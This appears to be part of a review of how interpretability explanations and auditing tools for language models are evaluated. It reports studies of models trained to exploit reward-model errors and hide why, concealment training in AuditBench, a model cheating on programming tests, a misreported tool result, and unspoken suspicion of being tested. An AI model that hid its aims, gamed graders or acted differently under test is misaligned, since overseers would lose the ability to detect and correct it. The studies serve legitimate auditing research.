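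An explanation might also help one observer but not others. Gemini succeeded with rules that Llama had judged, which is evidence against this for explanation training. Behaviour training did less well, and Pres and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Llama may have understood the vague rules differently. CST worked with two observers, but this does not show that reasoning trained for one would help the other. None of these studies tested whether the trained explanations help people.

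When a question contains a planted cue, the reasoning helps the observer most by stating the answer the model would have given without the cue. This is legitimate if the model really would have given that answer, but a model can learn to state it without learning to give reasons that apply to other questions. CST's weak results on general questions are consistent with this. In principle, a model could also hide its next answer in wording that only the observer understands, which would be a more deliberate form of leakage. None of the studies reports this. CST's rewritten examples make it less likely because they state the cue's influence in plain language. CST also penalises reasoning that leads the observer to see an influence where there was none.

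The most serious fear is that a model could learn to explain itself accurately in training but deceive people elsewhere. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a model that had learned to deceive would still explain itself accurately. Pres and colleagues did not test adversarial requests. They expect their method to miss rare behaviour because it rewards explanations only for behaviour that appears during training.

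## Does successful prediction show that an explanation is true?

A false explanation can lead an observer to correct predictions, so successful prediction is good evidence for an explanation only if the likely alternatives would have led to different predictions. A true explanation can also fail to improve an observer's predictions. Philosophers of science were debating how prediction relates to truth long before researchers tried to explain language models.

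### Barometers and storms

A false explanation can still produce good predictions. Someone who believed that falling barometers cause storms would be wrong, but they would still predict storms fairly well because a falling barometer is a good sign that one is coming. The same can happen with explanations of AI models. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants with low incomes, most of whom live in one district. An observer who wrongly thinks the model refuses people because they live in that district will still predict most of its decisions correctly.

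The barometer is a standard objection to the idea that explanation and prediction have the same structure. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), argued that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. In one of his examples, soap bubbles swelled under the rims of freshly washed hot glasses standing upside down on a plate, then shrank. The explanation combines the gas laws with the fact that the hot glasses had trapped cool air, which warmed and later cooled. Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have predicted what the bubbles would do.

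Hempel defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He called the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, "open to question". For example, measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the Earth's magnetic field varies during the day, without explaining why it does.

Even so, cases like the barometer meet Hempel's conditions for an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two well-known examples. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. One can also derive the height from the shadow using the same laws, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In the other example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. This follows from the true generalization that no man who takes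 the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. A common diagnosis is that these derivations fail to explain because they don't cite causes.

Counterfactual tests answer much of this objection. Someone who thinks barometers cause storms would wrongly predict a storm after pushing the needle down by hand. Cutting the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow does not change the pole's height. In the bank example, an experimenter can change the applicant's district and keep the income the same. Observation alone is often not enough. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can show the same statistical pattern as when B causes both A and C, but changing A affects C only in the first case. These experiments are far easier on a language model than on the weather, because the researcher controls every word of the input.

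How well counterfactuals expose a wrong explanation depends on what the experimenter changes. If every counterfactual moves the applicant to another district and also raises their income, the wrong explanation passes the test again. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which carry some of this risk because two features can change at once.

Prompt edits also show only which part of the input mattered. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, excluding accounts of the internal computation or training data that produced it. Renaming the parameters of randomNum showed that the names caused Gemma's mistake. Gemma may never have worked through the arithmetic, or may have done so and ignored the result. Neutral names would remove the error in either case, so this experiment cannot show which happened.

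Hempel's first claim also matters to prediction tests, because it implies that an explanation is inadequate if it could not have supported a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis develop. Syphilis seems to explain why a patient has paresis, but few people with syphilis develop paresis, so nobody would have predicted it. Hempel replied that a necessary condition for an event is not enough to explain it. He argued that otherwise, buying a ticket would explain why someone won the Irish sweepstakes.

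Scriven's explanation does better under a counterfactual test than it did in Hempel's assessment, because it correctly implies that the patient would not have had paresis without syphilis. Similar cases are common with language models, which can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a phrase in the prompt leads to odd behaviour in 40% of responses, and the behaviour disappears without the phrase. The phrase is clearly a cause, but Karvonen and colleagues' test would exclude this case because the change of 40 percentage points is below their threshold of 50. They acknowledge that the threshold makes some of their investigations unusable, and say that studying rarer behaviours would require more responses per experiment.

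### True explanations that do not help

An explanation that produces no uplift may be false, but the observer may also have known it already or been unable to use it. Zhong and colleagues found something close to the last case with their deepest planted rules, where the best white-box tool greatly improved the observer's list of relevant facts but improved its predictions much less.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) therefore separates the formal properties of a model from what people can do with it. On this view, an explanation can be true even if it helps nobody. User studies can test whether a person can predict the model on new inputs, but whether the model has a particular symmetry, for example, is a mathematical question that needs no user study.

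That seems right, but researchers then need another way to find out whether the explanation is true. They can do this for a planted rule or a simple mathematical property, but usually not for an unexpected answer from a large language model.

It is also unclear how well an observer with a perfect explanation would do. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running them. An observer's remaining errors therefore don't show how much a better explanation could improve the predictions, although uplift can still show which of two tools helps more.

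A score of zero is strong evidence of a problem with an explanation if several observers of different abilities make many mistakes and the explanation corrects none of them. It is very weak evidence if there was only one observer, who was nearly always right without the explanation. An auditor choosing a tool may not need to know whether its explanations are false or just add nothing to what the auditor knows, because even a true explanation that adds nothing is not worth paying for.

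### Beyond the tested inputs

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a case in which two explanations fit all the available data. A model translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might respond to men. Both explanations predict the neuron's activity perfectly until the text includes a female doctor or a man with another job.

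The example is hypothetical, but Lee and colleagues also cite a real one from Kissane and colleagues. A feature that seemed to represent refusal in conversations did not generalise to ordinary web text, even in the same model.

Claims in this field often go further than the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used several language models to compare the strength of 186 claims with the kind of evidence behind each. Each model judged between 34% and 51% of the claims too strong, but the models agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough. The paper's checklist of common errors includes claiming that a result is general after testing it on one kind of data.

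No finite set of tests can show that an explanation holds for every input, and this limit applies to any standard that relies on experiments. Hempel noted that even astronomers' predictions assume that no unexpected comet will hit Mars. Researchers can state which inputs an explanation is supposed to cover and test it on some that differ from those used to develop it. Prediction is well suited to this because rival explanations that give the same predictions for familiar inputs may give different ones for new inputs. It works less well if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently during them, because every test input then differs from ordinary use in a way that affects the model's behaviour.

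### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

People also use explanations to decide when to overrule a model, and an explanation that helps them predict its output may not help with this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model.

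The model was a formula that added up a contribution from each feature of the flat. Some participants saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the formula. The researchers chose the flats so that both versions gave the same rounded price in almost every case. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

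In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 flats, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Most people would have done better by accepting the model's price.

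The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this flat far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who could work out the model's price had stayed too close to it. In the fourth experiment, participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, and some were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the effect returned and people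 who could see the formula corrected the model less, but among people who were warned there was no significant difference.

These results show that one display can improve prediction and make another task harder, so a researcher who cares whether people catch a model's mistakes has to measure that directly. They do not show that being able to predict a model makes people worse at catching its mistakes. The eight-feature formula was the hardest version to predict, and people who saw it were among those who corrected the model too little. The amount of detail on the screen is a more likely cause. The experiments also involved only one simple model, a few unusual flats and people without special training.

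The visible formula did help the researchers, who used it to work out which flats the model would overprice and designed the test around them. An expert looking for a model's weaknesses may therefore benefit from the same details that distract someone making a routine decision.

Explanations have other uses in which prediction matters less. Lee and colleagues describe a medical model that first identifies features of a knee X-ray that doctors recognise, then uses them to assess arthritis. Its assessments improved when experts corrected the features. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes how the company Goodfire found biologically meaningful structure inside Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute. A biologist who learns about living things from such a model may not need to predict its outputs.

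### Why predict what anyone could run?

Someone with access to the target model can run it on the changed prompt to see what it does, so Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. A complete investigation of one behaviour, with Claude Opus planning the experiments, costs them only about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the target model.

Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a proxy for questions whose answers nobody can check. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, describe using white-box tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for signs that a model suspected a test without mentioning it, or was privately reasoning about how a grader would score its work. No experiment gives a definite answer to such questions, so it is hard to know how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues propose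 testing them on questions of a similar form that do have checkable answers. Success there would give more reason to trust a tool on the harder cases, and failure would be a bad sign.

The argument depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many of their cases depend on how the model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous sentence, and that white-box tools should be able to reveal such interpretations. But editing a prompt tests whether something caused a behaviour, whereas auditors sometimes only want to know whether the model has detected something.

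Researchers can partly check a tool's answers to that second kind of question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an NLA to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't observe the suspicion itself, so they tested whether the NLA's descriptions mentioned it more often when it was more likely:

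- They compared tests with ordinary use. The descriptions suggested suspicion in 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 actual tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.
- They altered the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious. The rate rose and fell accordingly.
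- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case.

This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions follow something related to suspicion. However, the rewriting also changed the artificial style of the prompts, and the descriptions could partly be following that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates are useful only for comparisons. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly.

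None of this shows that suspicion changed what the model did, and Karvonen and colleagues name that question as one of the hard cases they care about. A tool could be good at detecting a model's suspicion but poor at showing what the suspicion caused. Failure on their test is therefore stronger evidence against a tool's explanations of causes than against its descriptions of what a model has noticed.

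### Finding hypotheses or choosing between them

Another defence of white-box tools is that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. On this view, it is unfair to test whether a tool can be used to identify the correct hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, partly because the descriptions NLAs produce often contain false details.

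Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases from that paper:

- **Language switching.** Claude sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which the prompts were English translations but the answers were still in the original language.
- **Misreported tool result.** A calculation tool had been rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, because it had already worked out the answer itself.
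- **Planning in poetry.** Claude had a rhyme in mind for the second line of a couplet before it started writing that line.
- **Answer thrashing.** Claude kept giving a wrong answer that its own working contradicted, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer.

To test whether these causes could be guessed without the tool, they described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best hypotheses. They repeated this ten times with each model. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

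| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have learned the answers from it. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that hypotheses are easy to generate. They expect a leading model could suggest a roughly correct cause for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between hypotheses the harder and more valuable task.

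The experiment is small, and two of the cases are weak examples of discovery by a tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that memorised answers caused the thrashing before they used the NLA. The poetry case repeats an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues about another Claude model, and that finding might have been in the guessing models' training data. Karvonen and colleagues left the causes out of the descriptions but knew them when writing, so their wording may have made the guesses easier.

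The language-switching case also shows why a list of guesses may not be enough. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint of Russia. This gave the researchers a reason to look for faulty training data, which they found. The tool was useful because it favoured one hypothesis over others, which is the ability Karvonen and colleagues want to test. They agree that suggesting hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as searching many transcripts for anything strange.

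### Predicting and rebuilding activations

Some researchers test explanations against a model's activations instead of its decisions. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activated individual neurons in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored each description by how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

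This can reveal that a description is wrong about what a neuron responds to, even if the neuron doesn't affect the decisions in a prediction test. But a description can score well even when the neuron affects no decision that matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices about how to produce and score such descriptions account for most of the variation in their scores.

An NLA has to pass a more demanding test, because its reconstructor must rebuild a whole activation from the description. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

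FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the mean. If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs started at around 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

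Reconstruction can expose omissions that a prediction test would miss. If a description leaves out much of what an activation contains, the rebuilt activation will match the original poorly, even if the missing part doesn't affect the answer to a particular question. The verbalizer could in principle score well by hiding a code in its wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

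A description can produce a good reconstruction even if some of its statements are false. The NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate throughout training. For a passage about Korean records, one description named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true.

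### Changing the description to change the behaviour

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test whether a description identifies something that affects the model's behaviour. They edit the description, turn both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's real activation. If the description identified something the model was using, the model's behaviour should change to match the edit.

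Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

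The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description had captured how the model represented the situation, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

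Steering can provide evidence about internal causes that prompt edits cannot. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it for much the same reason that they did not let observers run the target model, so a tool could fail their test and still be useful to researchers who are free to intervene. However, successful steering shows only that the new activation can alter the behaviour. The model may not have relied on the original activation in the way the description suggests.

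### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should meet three standards, each with a different purpose. Claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a specified result would prove them wrong, so that engineers can test them before relying on them to repair a fault. They should be reproducible, meaning that they hold up when researchers repeat the analysis or vary the inputs, which matters when researchers are looking for faulty reasoning behind answers that seem fine. They should also predict what the model will do in new conditions, which can reveal failures before they happen.

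They rated four common types of method against these standards. Concept bottlenecks, like the one for knee X-rays, are models that must base their output on concepts chosen by experts. Probes are simple classifiers that look for a particular kind of information in activations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
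| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of them meets all three standards, though the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not experimental results. Lee and colleagues also argue that the first two standards alone are not enough. In the translation example, "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" are both reproducible on the original data, so researchers can only tell which is right by testing their different predictions about new sentences.

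Testing whether an explanation is reproducible can reveal that it depends on the analyst's arbitrary choices, which a single prediction score would miss. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a way to measure this dependence for claims about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. The analyst lists every combination of methods and settings that a competent person could defend, runs them all, and reports the largest share that lead to the same claim. If 60 of 100 analyses support one claim, the share is 60%. An auditor who will accept at most 5% disagreement would need a share of at least 95%.

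The paper concludes that circuit-level claims do not hold up under this kind of variation, but its evidence comes from one model and one task. The measure also cannot show that a claim is true, because every analysis might share the same mistake. Testing predictions on new inputs could still expose that mistake.

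## What do audits of models with planted behaviours add?

In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a habit or aim into a model, and an investigator has to work out what it is. The investigator can usually question the model freely, whereas an observer in a prediction test is not allowed to do so and has to forecast the model's decision on a given case. Researchers score a tool by comparing how often investigations reach the right answer with and without it.

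The games test whether an auditor can work out what to look for, a step that prediction tests skip. Karvonen and colleagues told their observers which behaviour to think about and which edit to consider, but the auditor of a new model has to start without that information.

### A model that played to its grader

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks and colleagues describe in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that imitates human raters by scoring the chatbot's responses. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit,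 which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open exploration, each team received one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, after finding the small part of the training data that described the invented errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. With only four teams and one model, the result is weak evidence about which methods are best, and Anthropic advises against using it to rank them.

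The fastest team finished with one researcher working for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one linked to text about reward model errors. But the researchers found the documents that revealed the planted behaviour just as easily by searching the training data for text similar to the same sentence, so the team's success doesn't show that the activations were needed. This problem is similar to the elicitation confounder, except that the alternative method is text search instead of prompting.

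The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from an omelette recipe in which the model had included chocolate. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the human players with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times from the same starting point. A single agent solved Marks and colleagues' game only 13% of the time, and it tended to fix on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these figures may be too favourable.

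### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* extends the method to 56 models with 14 different behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary replies. Others depend on the context. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, using two ways of planting it and two ways of teaching the model to hide it. To plant the behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents that described it. Before concealment training, according to *AuditBench*'s summary, document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models to about 9%. To teach concealment, the researchers rewrote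 the confessions to remove anything revealing. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten replies and others to avoid the original confessions as well, which made the second group better at hiding the behaviour.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one of these tools:

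- **Prefilling, user sampling and text completion.** The agent writes the start of the target model's reply, has the target write the user's message, or has it continue a piece of text outside the chat format.
- **Scaffolded versions of those three.** A second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results to the agent.
- **Petri.** An automated tester supplies summaries of 50 suspicious conversations with the target model.
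- **Five white-box tools.** These were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, and two kinds of steering, which alters the target's activations to make it more honest or more likely to confess.

The agent ran 896 investigations with each configuration, 16 per model. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows the overall success rates the paper reports.

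| Tool added to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

An agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct, with no penalty for wrong guesses. The success rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent would report a behaviour that the model does not have, which would matter a great deal in a real audit.

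White-box tools helped only with the easiest models. This table compares their average success with that of chat alone, in percentage points.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they taught concealment | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Confessions as bad examples | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Confessions as bad examples | −3.8 |

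Scaffolded text completion also worked far better on document-trained models, succeeding more than 80% of the time with either kind of concealment. This is probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On the hardest group, in the last row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Testing only on the first group would have made the tools look much better.

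Models with planted behaviours can also have accidental faults. In the first version of *AuditBench*, about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. As a result, some models finished a reply and then invented the user's answer to it. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The figures above come from the corrected versions.

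### Evidence that the investigator does not use

A tool can reveal the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. The researchers also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether the output contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate.

The agent often barely used the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it could prefill the target model's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped by producing the varied prompts that the agent failed to write itself.

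Other tools distracted agents from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents investigated these false reports. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified the planted deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone, but identified the planted strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone.

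Agents also misread good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

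Karvonen and colleagues think plausible hypotheses are easy to generate, but they were looking for the cause of a behaviour that someone had already noticed. *AuditBench*'s agents often had not seen the behaviour at all, which may explain why their failures seem to conflict with that view. A more capable agent might also do better with the same tools.

When an agent did follow up a clue from a tool, it could find the planted behaviour much more often. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. Two white-box tools raised this number. The sparse autoencoder raised it to 8, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and the activation oracle raised it to 14. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools, which rely on prompting,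 raised it to 15.

### Natural-language autoencoders in an audit

The best result for a white-box tool comes from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) to audit Marks and colleagues' model again. They based their investigator agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. The agent had to discover that the target model had learned that its odd habits exploited reward model errors. Without access to the target's training data, agents with the NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

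In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the response. Some of these described the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases. The NLA's training data did not include the documents about the invented errors. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on the same general data as the NLA, and it did not reliably help.

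The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the target model's training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the incriminating documents. Agents limited to the pretraining data usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the data tended to look in the later stages of training, where they expected the problem to be.

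An agent with the NLA and no training data still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA improved the agents' account of why the model behaved oddly, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The results also depended on the layer. The researchers read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

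The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the invented errors. It might have supplied some of this information from its own weights, as Li and colleagues found other verbalizers can. This would matter little to the auditor, because the information originally came from the target. But it would weaken the claim that the target was representing reward models when it added the chocolate.

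### Narrow training leaves traces

Training a model on a single topic can change its activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Converting this difference into words often revealed the topic of the training. They also added the difference to a model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With this change, a model trained to express love for cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "cozy cat coffee".

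An agent that received this information and could send the model five prompts identified the general subject of the model's training in 91% of cases. The best agent without the information did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. This is probably because every training example shares a theme, so keeping that theme active all the time helps the model do better in training. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the activations, most of the models they tested became worse at predicting their special training data and better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

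A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may be detecting a side effect of that training. Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training data, which greatly reduced this side effect in their experiments but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

This remedy turned out to be unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. (Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the mice and flies used in biology.) They used seven training methods, adjusted so that different versions of a model showed the same quirk about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder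 to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

The training method had a much larger effect. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour might arise. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit across quirks, tools and base models, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways. The exact rates may not apply to larger models, because theirs had only about one billion parameters.

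Unrealistic training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked whether planting a behaviour had damaged a model's other abilities. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61).

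The same problem affects prediction tests. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had given secret rules, this time by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. Some of the original models had learned to give only "yes" or "no", and one of them offered no reason at all when asked to explain itself, whereas the retrained version did. Damage from training can therefore weaken the baseline of asking the model, and so make a white-box tool look more useful than it would on an undamaged model. Wang and colleagues suggest repairing some of the damage by blending the trained model's weights with the original ones:

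blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q = 0 gives the original model, and q = 1 gives the fully trained version. A value in between can keep much of the planted behaviour while bringing the rest of the model closer to the original.

### Why plant behaviours at all?

Planted behaviours give researchers a known answer to check an audit against, so they can count how many problems it misses. If an investigator finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the tools may be poor or there may be nothing to find. Anthropic makes this argument for testing its auditing agents on planted behaviours, while accepting that artificial behaviours may not be typical of real ones.

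Some real threats also closely resemble the planted ones. Someone who trained a freely available model to favour a particular government and then distributed it would be doing roughly what *AuditBench*'s researchers did. Narrow faults can also arise by accident. Claude's habit of switching to Russian came from a faulty batch of training data, and tracing such a fault resembles Marks and colleagues' game. Traces of narrow training would be a clue in these cases, but they would help much less in finding an aim that emerged gradually from many kinds of training.

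Researchers can sometimes get a known answer without planting a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used the results of a large automated search for prompts that make models misbehave. The search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it had not, but none that led it to lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the adjustable parameters. This produced 64% of the effect of updating all of them for the false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

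The method also distinguished seven of the *AuditBench* behaviours from an ordinary model, so it has worked on both planted and natural behaviours. However, it can only test for behaviours the auditor already suspects, because the auditor must write examples of them. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### What one kind of test says about the other

Success in an audit is good evidence that a tool can point to the right subject, but weak evidence that it will improve predictions, because an auditor who can question the model needs only a hint. The label "AI governance" was enough to make an agent ask about regulation, and the model's answers then revealed the planted behaviour. An observer in a prediction test cannot ask anything, so the same label would be little help in predicting whether a particular change to the question would alter the reply.

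The difference is clearest for NLAs, which helped agents audit Marks and colleagues' model but did not help observers predict unplanned behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that the planted aim came from documents that explained it in words, so the model had already learned a description that the NLA could reproduce. Nobody had written an explanation of why Gemma misread a function's parameter names. The two studies also used different target models and NLAs, so this is only a guess.

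A method that improves predictions may still fail in an audit. Relevance patching improved predictions for Zhong and colleagues' planted rules, but their observers already knew which decision to study and which ten facts might matter. An auditor would first have to find a suspicious decision to apply the method to. *AuditBench* did not test gradient-based tools such as relevance patching.

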